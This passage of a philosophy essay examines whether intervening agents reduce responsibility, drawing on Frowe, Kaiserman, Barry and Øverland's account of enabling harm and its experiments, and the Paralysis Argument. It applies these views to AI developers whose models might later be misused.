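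Haque's limit would also work badly for compensation. Suppose a driver's worn brakes create a 1 percent chance of $500,000 in damage. It may be unreasonable to expect the driver to spend much more than $5,000 to remove that risk. But if the driver does nothing and the accident happens, the driver owes the property's owner $500,000. A developer that fails to prevent a disaster could likewise owe far more than prevention would have cost.

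### How longer chains affect the odds

If intervening agents do not in themselves reduce responsibility, something else must explain why distant contributors often seem less responsible. Frowe's main explanation is that they can usually foresee less. A store clerk who sells a gun that is later used in a robbery knows much less than a friend who lends the robber a gun for that purpose. This difference matters whether or not anyone else handles the gun in between.

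Kadish suggested a more general link between intervening agents and foreseeability. He wrote that if a harm requires a second person to act, this reduces the probability that it will happen. Suppose a catastrophe requires three people to make harmful choices one after another, and that each has a 50 percent chance of doing so if the previous person has. The chance that all three do is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent.

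A fourth such choice would lower it to 6.25 percent. If every case were like this, the number of intervening agents would be a useful proxy for how foreseeable the harm was.

But the people who might intervene do not always form a chain. Suppose Firm A's model reaches 1,000 people who might misuse it, and each of them independently has a 0.1 percent chance of using it in an attack. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one of them does is therefore

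1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63 percent.

Firm A could truthfully say about each of these people that they would almost certainly never attack anyone. Still, at least one of them would more likely than not attack someone. With 5,000 such people, the chance of this would be over 99 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the people choose independently. If there were a 50 percent chance that the model was useless for attacks of this kind, and nobody would attack without its help, the overall chance would fall to about 32 percent and could never exceed 50 percent, no matter how many people had access.

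Chains and crowds can also occur together. If only one in ten of the people who tried to carry out an attack would succeed, the chance of a successful attack by at least one of the 1,000 would be about 10 percent. But if Firm A gave access to 10,000 such people, the chance would return to 63 percent. Adding obstacles makes a harm less foreseeable, but adding users can offset that effect, so we can infer little from the number of steps between a developer and a catastrophe unless we also know how many people could take them.

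More steps can even make a harm more likely within a single chain. Frowe compares this to a relay race, in which four runners can easily carry the baton a distance that one runner might be too tired to finish. Dividing a harmful project likewise makes each person's part easier, and people may be more determined to do their part if they see that others are committed. Firm A might not have been able to afford the research that made its method dangerous, and Firm B might not have started without Firm A's results.

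Bazargan-Forward's counterexample, in which an upstream agent might lead either of two people to act, is also a reason not to treat distance as a measure of risk. The likely route to harm has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent. The unlikely route has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. (Bazargan-Forward's article mistakenly gives this as 0.0025 percent, but 0.0025 is the probability as a fraction.) The upstream agent's act therefore carries a total risk of 90.5 percent.

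Now suppose the harm comes about by the unlikely route. The downstream agent's act carried a 5 percent risk. The upstream agent's act carried a much smaller risk, 0.25 percent, if we count only the route by which the harm happened, but a much larger one, 90.5 percent, if we count both routes. Counting both seems right when they lead to the same kind of harm. Someone who knowingly makes a death 90 percent likely cannot excuse themselves by saying that it happened in a way they did not expect.

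People are often responsible for a result even when they misunderstand how it comes about. If I shoot someone dead without knowing that my gun propels its bullets electrically, I am no less responsible for the death. For the same reason, it would be enough that Firm A could have foreseen a large enough risk of that kind of attack, even if it did not predict the particular terrorist or plan. Whether anyone can foresee even that much over fifty years is a separate problem.

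Foreseeability also matters less for people who want the harm to happen. In another of Frowe's cases, a man takes one of the six bullets out of his revolver to make it lighter, then aims at his enemy and shoots him dead. Taking out the bullet made the death less likely, but the man is no less responsible for it. Firm A does not want anyone to die, so unlike this man, it can appeal to low odds.

### When the harm was equally foreseeable

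Foreseeability may not explain every case. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman imagines that someone plants a bomb outside an enemy's house, lights the fuse and kills him. In a variation, the fuse fizzles out, but a passer-by who also hates the victim notices and relights it. Kaiserman thinks the person who planted the bomb is substantially less responsible for the death in the variation, even though the death was just as foreseeable.

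This supports Hosein less than it seems to, because Kaiserman thinks the person who planted the bomb is also less responsible in a variation where lightning relights the fuse. A passer-by's free choice therefore has no special effect. Kaiserman's explanation is that lighting the fuse was enough to kill the victim in the original case, given the normal circumstances, but only contributed to the death in the variations, where the passer-by or the lightning supplied the rest.

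Kaiserman's explanation works only if some causes contribute more than others. But according to Justice Everywhere's *Introduction* to a blog symposium on war and causation, Carolina Sartorio argues that nothing can be "more of a cause" than something else in any sense that bears on moral responsibility. If she is right, we need another explanation of Kaiserman's bomb cases, or we should stop thinking that the person who planted the bomb is less responsible when someone else relights the fuse.

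Firm A would prefer Kaiserman's view, because releasing a model was not enough by itself to cause a catastrophe in 2080. But on this view, a terrorist's involvement would reduce Firm A's responsibility no more than a storm or an equipment failure that contributed as much.

It is also unclear how large Firm A's contribution would be. Kaiserman says that when we assign responsibility, we tend to treat whatever is normal as part of the background rather than as another cause. "Normal" can mean common or permitted, and criminals' attempts to exploit new technology are common but not permitted. If we treat these attempts as part of the background, Firm A's release looks much closer to being enough to cause the harm.

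### How the last agent can wrong an earlier one

Bazargan-Forward claims that the vandal in Bulldozer 1 wrongs the careless worker as well as the owner. This could explain why the last person to act seems worse, without reducing anyone else's responsibility. Suppose the worker remembers the keys, turns on a security camera and sees the vandal walking toward the machine. What the vandal does next will determine whether the worker has contributed to a theft. The worker never had that kind of power over the vandal, because leaving the keys behind only gave the vandal an opportunity. So the worker can complain that the vandal made him a contributor to the theft, but the vandal has no similar complaint against him.

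This complaint has limits, because we do not generally have a right that other people avoid actions that would leave us owing money. Bazargan-Forward's principle applies when someone uses what we did for a wrongful purpose we reject, makes us potentially liable as a result, and was already obliged not to act that way. The vandal meets all these conditions.

The vandal therefore acts worse than the worker, other things being equal, because he commits an additional wrong. That wrong does not make the worker's carelessness any less bad. A gale could also have made the worker contribute to damage he never wanted. By the same reasoning, a terrorist could be worse than Firm A without changing how responsible Firm A is.

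A developer is harder to see as a victim if it foresaw the misuse. In Firearm Dump, the closest case in Bazargan-Forward's article, a man too lazy to dispose of his gun collection properly throws the guns out of his car window as he drives through a high-crime part of town. He does not want anyone to use them, but predictably a criminal picks one up and commits a murder. Bazargan-Forward says that the murderer wronged this man, odd as that sounds, but that the man is in no position to complain, because complaining would be hypocritical after he showed so little concern for other people's safety.

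Bazargan-Forward also argues that we can be wronged in ways we foresaw and could easily have avoided. Someone who goes out for ice cream knowing that she will probably be mugged is still wronged if it happens. That is true, but she endangers only herself, while the man with the guns endangers others, as a developer might.

The principle can still apply to a developer that foresaw misuse, as long as the developer genuinely rejected the terrorist's aim. The terrorist would then wrong the developer as well as his victims, though the developer would have no standing to complain and would be no less responsible. This second wrong is trivial next to mass murder, so it can explain very little of why the terrorist seems so much worse than the developer. His intention to kill explains more, but Bazargan-Forward leaves intentions out of the comparison by assuming that neither agent intends the harm.

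The principle is less convincing when Firm B is careless. If Firm A licensed its model to Firm B for profit, then Firm A wanted Firm B to build on it. Firm B's purpose of selling a product also need not be wrongful, even if it was wrong to skip the safety tests.

### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

Zimmerman and Kaiserman both argue that it is a mistake to picture responsibility as a pie, with smaller slices the more people there are. People who think that intervening agents reduce responsibility may be picturing it this way. The picture comes naturally, and therapists sometimes use it when they ask patients who feel excessive guilt to draw a pie chart of how responsible everyone was for what happened. This may well help the patients even if the picture is mistaken.

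Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because there are more contributions than were needed to cause the harm. Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that neither assassin is any less responsible because of the other. Each did everything he would have done alone, with the same result. If responsibility were a fixed sum, each would be only half as responsible as a lone killer, and an assassin could halve his responsibility by bringing a second assassin.

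Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about a case in which two assassins shoot a victim so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is still as responsible as a lone killer would be. Kaiserman thinks each is less responsible, because his shot only contributed to the death. But Kaiserman would give the same answer if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident while lying on a shelf. Nobody else would then bear the remaining share of responsibility, so any reduction must come from what the assassin himself contributed.

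A mathematical measure by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern also shows how degrees of responsibility can fail to add up to a fixed total. They calculate a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on what that person did. If a motion passes by 5 votes to 4, it already depends on each of the five votes in favor, so N is 0 and all five voters have a score of 1. If it passes by 9 votes to 0, four other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a score of one-fifth. The scores add up to 5 in the first vote and 1.8 in the second.

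In Fuel, the owner would have survived without any one of the ten people, so all ten score 1, wherever they stand in the line. Firm A, Firm B and the terrorist also score 1 each, as long as the catastrophe required all of them. Kaiserman rejects the measure because he thinks giving the nine voters lower scores repeats the mistake about the pie. The formula also leaves out what people knew and intended, so equal scores do not mean equal blame.

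Compensation differs from blame because the victims' losses set a total. If a catastrophe causes $9 billion of damage and three parties are responsible, the victims should not receive $9 billion from each. Firm A might reasonably pay a third, but that would not make it one-third to blame. If the terrorist died penniless and Firm B went bankrupt, Firm A might have to pay much more, even though its conduct was no worse.

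## Enabling harm as a third category between doing and allowing

A later agent's choice might also change what kind of wrong Firm A committed, since neither doing harm nor allowing it describes the firm's conduct well. Barry and Øverland developed their account of enabling harm to deal with a similar problem in world trade. In 2003 a *New York Times* editorial said that American cotton subsidies were killing farmers in Burkina Faso. In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?* (2012), Barry and Øverland replied that a subsidy does not kill people in the way that a bombing campaign does, but that a country whose subsidies drive poor farmers out of business does more than fail to help them. They concluded that such a country enables harm, and they made this idea central to their book *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016).

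### The two-part test

Their test asks two questions about a person and a harm:

1. Can we explain how the person was relevant to the harm by pointing to something the person did? If so, there is a relevant action.
2. Does an unbroken sequence run from that action to the harm? If so, there is a complete causal process.

Someone does harm if there is both a relevant action and a complete causal process, and allows harm if there is neither. Someone enables harm if there is a relevant action but no complete causal process.

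The standard cases involve a cart on a hill, and Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, traces them to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. In Push, Sue pushes a cart standing at the top of the hill. It rolls down and injures Bill, who is sitting at the bottom. Sue does harm because her push is a relevant action and starts a physical process that carries energy and momentum through the cart to Bill.

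In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling. Sue could stop it by putting a rock in its way, but she doesn't. She is relevant to Bill's injury only because of something she failed to do, and no process runs from her to him, so she allows harm.

In Remove, the cart is rolling toward a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away, and the cart hits Bill. She enables the harm because she did something relevant to it, but no complete process runs from her through the cart to Bill. If she kicked the rock into a tree, a complete process would connect her to the damage to the tree, but still not to Bill's injury.

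In Interpose, the cart has started rolling by accident, and Bill will be fine if he can get out of its path. Sue puts down a rock that blocks his escape, and the cart hits him. She adds an obstacle instead of removing one, but again none of the cart's motion comes from her, so she enables harm.

In Dislodge, as in Remove, Sue takes away a rock and a cart injures Bill, but here the rock was holding the cart in place at the top of the hill. Barry and Øverland conclude that Sue does harm, because she releases the energy stored in the cart. Similarly, a man who opens a dam and floods the town below does harm, even though he does not push the water.

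They need to count the release of energy as part of a complete process. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that pulling the trigger on many guns fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. Without Dislodge, shooting someone might therefore count as enabling.

The only difference between Remove and Dislodge is whether the cart was already moving. It is hard to say which case better fits a developer whose model gives a terrorist the knowledge to build a weapon. A terrorist who has been trying to build one for years is a bit like a rolling cart, while someone who would never have tried without the model is more like a cart held in place. But the comparison is limited, because people do not store up attacks the way a cart on a hill stores energy.

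Barry and Øverland's case for a third category rests partly on how people judge these examples. Nearly everyone agrees about Push and Stay Back, and their judgments are supposed not to depend on what Sue knew or how easily she could have acted differently. Philosophers disagree about Remove, which Bennett and Quinn would describe as doing harm and Foot as allowing it. People are also more inclined to think that Sue does harm in Remove if she knew that Bill would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone. Barry and Øverland think such a case probably belongs in neither category because it fits both so poorly.

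### Giving rise to cost

A third category matters morally only if enablers owe something different from doers and allowers. Barry and Øverland argue that they do, using the idea of giving rise to cost. You give rise to cost when your presence, movements or actions result in harm to someone else.

To apply this idea, imagine the same scene without Sue. Bill would be unhurt in Push and Remove, but the cart would still hit him in Stay Back. In Push and Remove, therefore, he can complain that he would be fine if Sue had not been around. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, takes this complaint to be a powerful reason why doers and enablers have stricter responsibilities than people who merely fail to help. (Overdetermined harms are an exception, because the victim would have been harmed even without any one contributor.)

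Doers and enablers both give rise to cost, so something else has to explain why doers owe more. Woollard reports that Barry and Øverland attribute the difference to doers having more control over whether they give rise to cost. In Push, Sue decides whether there will be any danger at all, whereas in Remove, lifting a rock hurts someone only because a cart she did not set in motion happens to be coming.

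Barry and Øverland support the ranking with three cases in which a runaway cart will crush one of your limbs unless you put a heavy rock in front of it:

- In Allowing, a second cart is heading for Sue. You have only one rock, and if you use it to protect your limb, you cannot save her life.
- In Enabling, the rock is already in the path of the second cart. If you take it to protect your limb, that cart will kill Sue.
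- In Doing, there is no second cart, but the only place where the rock will protect you is on top of an innocent person, whose skull it will crush.

They think you may protect your limb in Allowing but not in Doing. They also think protecting it in Enabling is plainly wrong, though arguably less wrong than in Doing. If they are right, you must sacrifice much more to avoid enabling a death than to prevent one. Woollard does not share their confidence about Enabling.

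The difference between enabling and doing is easier to see when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose a car carrying one person is rolling toward a cliff, and an obstacle will stop it. Barry and Øverland think you may take the obstacle and use it to stop another car carrying two people, although you may not kill one person to save two.

They apply the same reasoning to trade. In their example, poverty would kill 10,000 people in one country and 1,000 in another. A subsidy would prevent all the deaths in the first country but raise deaths in the second to 2,000, cutting the total from 11,000 to 2,000. They find it plausible that the subsidy would be permissible, although hardly anyone thinks we may kill 1,000 people to save 10,000. They admit that some will object even to moving the obstacle, because the person it was protecting was in no danger until somebody moved it.

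### Three experiments on ordinary judgments

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), tested whether people without philosophical training recognize the third category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 American users of MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one version of Push, Stay Back, Interpose or Remove, and 30 people responded to each version. In the "culpable" versions, the agent knew that the victim would be injured and could easily have prevented the injury or refrained from acting. In the "innocent" versions, the agent did not know about the danger and could not have been expected to.

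In the first experiment, participants had to describe the case as either doing harm or allowing harm. In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm." In the third, they rated how strongly they agreed that the agent should compensate the victim, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (fully agree).

| Case and version | Chose "doing" when there were two options | Chose "doing" / "allowing" / "enabling" when there were three | Average agreement that the agent should compensate |
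|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 83% | 80% / 7% / 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, innocent | 57% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 4.87 |
| Interpose, culpable | 60% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, innocent | 40% | 7% / 17% / 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove, culpable | 63% | 33% / 30% / 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, innocent | 20% | 13% / 23% / 63% | 2.50 |
| Stay Back, culpable | 10% | 3% / 77% / 20% | 4.27 |
| Stay Back, innocent | 7% | 3% / 80% / 17% | 2.63 |

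When participants had only two options, their judgments about Interpose and Remove fell between those about Push and Stay Back. When they had three, "enabling" was the most common answer for both versions of Interpose and Remove. This is roughly what Barry and Øverland's account predicts.

Two results fit less well. In the culpable version of Remove, participants split almost evenly between "enabling" (11), "doing" (10) and "allowing" (9). More than half chose "enabling" for the innocent version of Push, even though Barry and Øverland treat Push as a clear case of doing harm whatever the agent knows. Some participants may have used "enabling" to mean something like contributing to harm without being at fault. If so, they were not applying the two-part test, in which fault plays no role.

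The compensation results are more useful for thinking about Firm A. Participants did not give enablers a fixed place halfway between doers and allowers. They thought that culpable enablers should compensate the victim about as much as culpable doers should, and more than culpable allowers. They treated innocent enablers like innocent allowers, and held both less responsible for compensation than innocent doers. (With only 30 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences.)

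A developer that knew its model would cause a particular injury could therefore expect little sympathy if it argued that it had only enabled the injury. But Firm A knows at most that there is a risk, and the experiments did not test cases where the agent knows only of a risk. The cases also did not include a second person who chooses to do harm. The carts in Interpose and Remove just roll down the hill. Carro and Lagnado's hacking story does include such a person, and their participants blamed him more than the developer, so results about carts may not carry over to misuse.

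### Disputes about what counts as enabling

Woollard agrees that actions and unbroken sequences both matter, but thinks Barry and Øverland's account of a complete causal process is too narrow. She asks what the transfer and release of energy have in common, and whether anything else could play the same role. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, a donor sends money through online banking or a legislature enacts a law, an unbroken sequence seems to connect the act to its results, but energy and momentum do not explain it. Barry and Øverland chose not to extend their analysis to such cases. This is a serious gap for applying their account to AI, because selling access to a model or publishing it online is much more like a bank transfer than pushing a cart.

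Woollard also argues that it matters who owns a barrier. In her Drive-Away cases, a boulder is rolling toward Victor, who cannot get off the slope, and a parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder crushes Victor. If the car belongs to Victor, Woollard thinks Bob does harm. We normally assume that other people will leave our property alone while we are using it, so the absence of Victor's car counts as part of the sequence that kills him. If the car is Bob's, its absence is only a condition that lets the boulder through, and Bob enables harm.

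Suppose a snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he drives to the hospital right away. Woollard thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's. If we classify both cases simply as enabling harm, we can't tell from that label whether Bob may take the car.

Barry replies that Bob enables harm in both cases, but that taking Victor's car is worse because it violates Victor's property rights. Bob would also lose more by giving up the use of his own car. Barry sees nothing strange about one category containing acts that differ so much. Allowing someone to be harmed when you could easily save her is far worse than allowing it when you would lose both legs in the rescue, but you allow harm either way. Barry also wants to be able to classify an act before judging it morally. If we have to settle who has a right to the car before we can say whether Bob does harm, we have already made part of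 the moral judgment in classifying the act.

This is a reasonable defense of the category, but it makes it less informative. To judge how serious the wrong was, we need to know not only that someone enabled a death, but also who owned the barrier and how burdensome it would have been to leave it alone.

Woollard still regards enabling as a kind of allowing. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because she also thinks that allowing harm through action differs morally from allowing it through inaction. Barry replies that enablers give rise to cost and allowers do not, which makes enablers more like doers. On either view, Sue would owe Bill more for removing the rock than for failing to put one there.

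Samuel Rickless takes the more radical position that every removal of a barrier against an existing threat counts as allowing harm. He argues that people who enable harm without malice are morally on a par with people who merely fail to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of his examples, in which a doctor seems only to let a patient die even though she acts, by unplugging him from a respirator to save five others.

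An example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan seems to count against Rickless. Someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a net to catch him and then runs off to do other work. The man's enemy removes the net, and the man dies. The enemy seems to have killed him. Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. He argues that if a passerby had moved the net to catch five other people, we would think the passerby had only allowed the man to die.

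Barry and Øverland's limb case is a good test of this reply, because you have no ill will toward Sue when you take the rock that protects her. If it still seems much worse to take the rock than to keep one you already have, then malice doesn't fully explain the difference. But anyone who shares Woollard's doubts about the limb case will not find this decisive.

On Rickless's view, Firm A, which has no malice toward the people of 2080, would owe them no more than a bystander would. But he defends this view for people who remove a barrier against an existing threat, and he treats Gallows differently. In Gallows, an innocent man is standing on a trap door with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever. Rickless counts this as doing harm, because nothing was threatening the man before. If the terrorist of 2080 had no means of attacking anyone until he got the model, Firm A helped to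 create the threat rather than removing a barrier against an existing one.

### Supplying someone who will do harm

Barry gives an example much closer to Firm A than any of the cart examples. A rich country enables harm if it sells arms to a dictatorship that uses them to terrorize its population. Yet he describes knowingly providing others with the means of doing harm as "a particularly problematic way of contributing to harm."

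For this claim, Barry cites pages of the book about what he and Øverland call boosting factors, which make enabling harm harder to justify. The book draws on their 2012 article, in which they argue that reasons against enabling harm can become stronger when the harm comes about through other agents' harmful acts. This is nearly the opposite of Hosein's principle. Hosein thinks that a freely acting soldier or dictator makes the arms supplier less responsible, whereas Barry and Øverland think the supplier should have been willing to give up more.

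You may not give a loaded gun to someone who you have good reason to suspect will kill an innocent person with it, even if doing so is the only way to save your own life. But if such a person is about to get a loaded gun from elsewhere, you don't have to sacrifice your life to prevent it.

Barry and Øverland draw a similar conclusion about less direct help. Suppose you buy oil from a regime, knowing that it will spend the money on terrorizing people who would otherwise be fine. Although you supply no weapons, they think you may not do this even to avoid losing a limb, and perhaps not even to save your life. Subsidies usually lack this feature, since the farmers who receive them grow and sell crops and do not use the money to attack anybody.

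Other kinds of enabling are much easier to justify. If Sue sees that someone is about to shoot at her and ducks, the bullet may kill Bill, who is standing behind her. Her body would have shielded him, so by ducking she removed an obstacle to the harm. Barry and Øverland do not think she has to stand still.

Their judgment about the gun conflicts with Haque's view that nobody is required to die to avoid contributing indirectly to a killing. Frowe's case of Albert, who informs on a woman hiding in an attic, gives their judgment some support. If the Nazis had threatened to kill Albert for keeping quiet, we might well excuse him for informing, but it would be strange to call it permissible.

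It is less clear that the recipient's wrongdoing explains why handing over the gun is so hard to justify. Suppose Bob needs treatment for a snakebite, but his car is shielding Victor from a boulder. Woollard thinks Bob may drive away, even though he knows Victor will die. Someone who hands over their own gun to save their life might be less certain that anyone will die, but Barry and Øverland think this is impermissible. So neither knowledge nor ownership accounts for the difference. One possible explanation is that the gun goes to a murderer, whereas Victor is killed by a boulder. Another is that Bob removes protection he happened to be providing, whereas the gun's owner adds a new danger.

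We can separate these explanations by replacing the murderer with a toddler. Giving a loaded gun to a toddler in a crowded room seems no easier to justify, even though the toddler would not be doing anything wrong. This suggests that supplying the danger matters more than the recipient's wickedness. If so, a developer would not be in a much better position morally when a careless company makes its model dangerous than when a terrorist does, provided that it could foresee both equally well.

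Neither the article nor Barry's reply explains why selling arms counts as enabling rather than doing. The physical sequence looks unbroken. The seller ships a rifle, a soldier fires it, and a bullet hits someone. The most natural explanation is that the soldier's decision interrupts the process. Since the two-part test contains nothing about decisions, this explanation requires the added assumption that a free choice is not an ordinary link in a causal process. Hart and Honoré's principle depends on much the same assumption, and Moore gives good reasons to reject it.

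If Moore is right, the arms seller may be closer to Sue in Push than Barry allows. Woollard's theory could point the same way. As Barry describes it, a fact can form part of a harmful sequence if it is a positive fact and not merely the absence of something. It is a positive fact that a dictator has rifles, or that a terrorist has a model that can help him design a weapon.

Most people would hesitate to say that a gun shop kills the people its customers shoot, and no philosopher in this debate has a settled account of how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argued in 2023 that how we draw this distinction for the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

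### The argument for lighter responsibility

A developer could use the idea of enabling to argue as follows:

1. When other people use a developer's model to do harm, the developer only enables that harm.
2. Enabling harm weighs less than doing it. Enablers do not have to give up as much to avoid the harm, and they owe less afterward.
3. The developer therefore bears less responsibility than if it had done the harm itself.

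We can test this argument on three things Firm A might do. It might sell access to its model while keeping the model on its own computers. It might release the model's weights (its trained parameters), so that anyone could download, run and modify the model and the firm could never recall it. Or it might remove a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons.

The first premise fits released weights fairly well if we accept Barry's view of arms sales. Firm A gives people a powerful tool, and everything after that happens on their computers and at their direction. The premise still relies on the unexplained assumption that these users' choices interrupt the causal process.

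Selling access is a less comfortable fit. If a customer asks for a weapon design and then builds the weapon, Firm A is in much the same position as an arms dealer. But suppose the customer tells the model to break into a hospital's computers, and it does so from Firm A's servers. The customer has already made the harmful choice, and an electronic process then runs from the firm's own equipment to the hospital. Barry could still call this enabling, because Firm A offered the service before the customer decided to misuse it. Even so, an arms dealer does not usually keep the rifle and fire it whenever a customer asks. (It is a further question whether a complete causal process runs from a developer to harm that an AI system causes on its own initiative.)

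Removing a safeguard resembles Remove, but McMahan's account treats some removals as doing harm and others as merely allowing it. You merely allow harm if you withdraw protection that you provided and that either needs your continued effort or is not yet working. Firm A provides its own filter and has to keep running it, so the firm would seem to merely allow harm by removing it. If Firm B strips out safeguards that Firm A trained into the model, it removes working protection that someone else provided, and would count as doing harm. Barry and Øverland would presumably say that both firms enable harm.

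But the filter protects people from a danger that Firm A itself created. If Bob had started the boulder rolling, parked his car in its path, and then driven away, we would not say that he merely enabled Victor's death, let alone merely allowed it, because he also set the boulder in motion.

The same is true if Firm A never installs a filter. Firm A built and sold the model, so comparing it to Sue in Stay Back, who fails to put a rock in front of the cart, leaves out part of what it did. A carmaker that sells a car without brakes has failed to install brakes, but it has also sold a dangerous car.

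Earlier actions can also change how much a later failure to act matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's Poisoner case, someone has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Jason Hanna argues that she must warn the drinker even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning. An ordinary bystander should save the five. If Firm A discovers a dangerous flaw after releasing its model, it is more like the poisoner than the bystander, although it meant no harm.

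The second premise has different problems. Barry and Øverland ask less of enablers because enablers have less control, but a firm that sells access to an AI model has a great deal of control. It can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. If it sees that a customer is planning an attack and keeps answering their requests, it resembles someone who hands a loaded gun to a likely murderer. On Barry and Øverland's view, the firm could not justify this even if refusing would cause it very large losses.

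A firm that releases weights can say more truthfully that it has no control over what users do, but it had complete control until the release and chose to give it up. Likewise, a driver who jumps out of a moving car is not excused by the fact that they were no longer steering when it hit someone.

Firm A might add that it had no reason to suspect any particular person who downloaded the model. This differs from the gun case, but the difference is probably not very important if the firm had good reason to think that at least one of those people would use the model to kill.

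A better defense of releasing weights is that the model would help people. An open model might help researchers develop treatments, and the number of lives saved seems to justify enabling harm more easily than doing harm. Barry and Øverland's judgment about the gun rules out an appeal to the supplier's own losses, but they do not say whether you may hand over the gun to save five other people. Justice Everywhere's *A Symposium on The Ethics of Indirect Intervention* summarizes an argument by Frowe about foreign governments that help justified rebellions. Rebels usually kill some innocent people, and Frowe argues that it can be wrong for a government to enable those deaths if it could have prevented more harm than it did. By the same reasoning, Firm A would have to show more than a net benefit from open release. If it could achieve most of the same good by selling access and watching for misuse,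 it would need a strong reason to release the weights instead.

A firm's purpose in removing a safeguard also matters. If you may not take the rock that protects Sue even to save your own limb, Firm A can hardly justify removing a filter to save on running costs. It has a better argument if the filter also stops doctors from getting information they need to treat patients. Removing it would be more like taking an obstacle from in front of one car to save two people in another.

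The experiments by Barry and colleagues give little support to the claim that enablers who are at fault owe less afterward than doers. Participants asked much less of enablers than of doers only when the agent could not have known about the danger. The argument for lighter responsibility therefore works best for a developer that could not have foreseen the harm. Such a developer already has a good defense against blame, and calling it an enabler might also spare it from having to pay.

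## Harm that reaches future generations through many other people's choices

In the cases so far, only a few agents have stood between Firm A and the people it might harm. Over fifty years there would be millions, and many of them would never have been born if people in the 2020s had acted slightly differently. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) ask what follows if we trace harm through all of these people. They direct their argument at philosophers who think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and conclude that this view requires us to do as little as possible with our lives. They consider this conclusion absurd and offer it as a challenge to the usual views about harm.

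### The Paralysis Argument

Suppose you drive to the supermarket. Your car delays some drivers by a moment and lets others arrive sooner. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can affect which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg. If your trip changes which one does, a different child is born. That child will later hold up traffic, meet people and have children, which changes the timing of more conceptions, so the effects of your trip grow from one generation to the next.

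Some of the people who exist because of your trip will hurt others. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. Once your trip has changed the identities of a few thousand drivers, we can expect deaths that would not have happened if you had stayed at home. We can also expect it to have prevented about as many, because some drivers who would have killed someone were never born. Many of the victims would have existed anyway, so the argument does not assume that an act can harm people whose birth it led to.

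MacAskill and Mogensen combine these facts with claims about moral reasons:

1. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing the same amount of harm.
2. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to provide benefits of the same size.
3. Reasons to provide benefits are no stronger than reasons to let people receive them.
4. You have no more reason to expect unforeseeable harms, or unforeseeable benefits, if you go out than if you sit still at home.
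5. If you go out, you do the resulting harms and provide the resulting benefits. If you sit still, you merely allow whatever happens.
6. The unforeseeable effects therefore count against going out, and they involve so many people that they outweigh anything you can foresee, such as having milk.

One of Foot's cases shows why benefits do not simply cancel harms. You are driving to the beach to save five people from the tide, and can only get there in time by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must not, even though five people would benefit. To support the claim about letting people receive benefits, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a single vial of medicine. You could use it to save one person, but you should clearly leave it for someone else who could save five with it.

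Some invented weights show how the claims work together. Let causing a death count as −10, allowing a death as −1, and either saving a life or letting someone else save it as +1. If a death and a rescue are equally likely, going out scores

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5,

while sitting still scores

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.

This matters for Firm A because your trip harms people through other people's choices. If later choices never break the causal chain, almost everything anyone does will harm future people. That looks like a good reason to want a shield, a rule under which a later person's choice stops an earlier person from counting as having done harm.

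Hart and Honoré's principle does not clear the shopper of responsibility for most road deaths, because it does not cover carelessness, and most drivers who kill someone are careless at worst. A principle that did clear the shopper would have to cover carelessness, so it would also clear Firm A when Firm B skips its safety tests.

### What Arms Trader shows

Some philosophers have suggested a broader exemption for harm that comes about through other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen quote Quinn, who thought the doctrine of doing and allowing might not apply to harms that are "remote from what we do" and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongful agency. They also cite *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* (2012), where Woollard considers the idea that bringing about harm through another agent's voluntary action "might not count as harming."

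They reply that this confuses a point about words with a point about morality. Foot observed that "having someone killed is not strictly *killing* him," but added that it seems just the same morally. Saying that Charles Manson killed many people may give the false impression that he held the knife himself. Saying that Hitler and Stalin killed millions doesn't give that impression, because everyone knows they acted through others.

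MacAskill and Mogensen then give a case called Arms Trader. A brutal dictatorship offers to buy a large quantity of weapons from you, and you foresee that it will use them to oppress and murder civilians. If you refuse, the dictator will buy the same weapons from a less scrupulous competitor, so refusing will not save anyone. They still think you should refuse, and they explain why with the doctrine of doing and allowing. You would become an active party to the civilians' suffering only if you sold the weapons. That explanation works only if you can do harm through someone else's voluntary act.

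Most people will probably agree that you should refuse the sale, but we can explain why it is wrong without implying that the seller does harm. Barry would say that the seller enables the murders, and Kadish might call the seller an accomplice. It may also be wrong to make money from murder.

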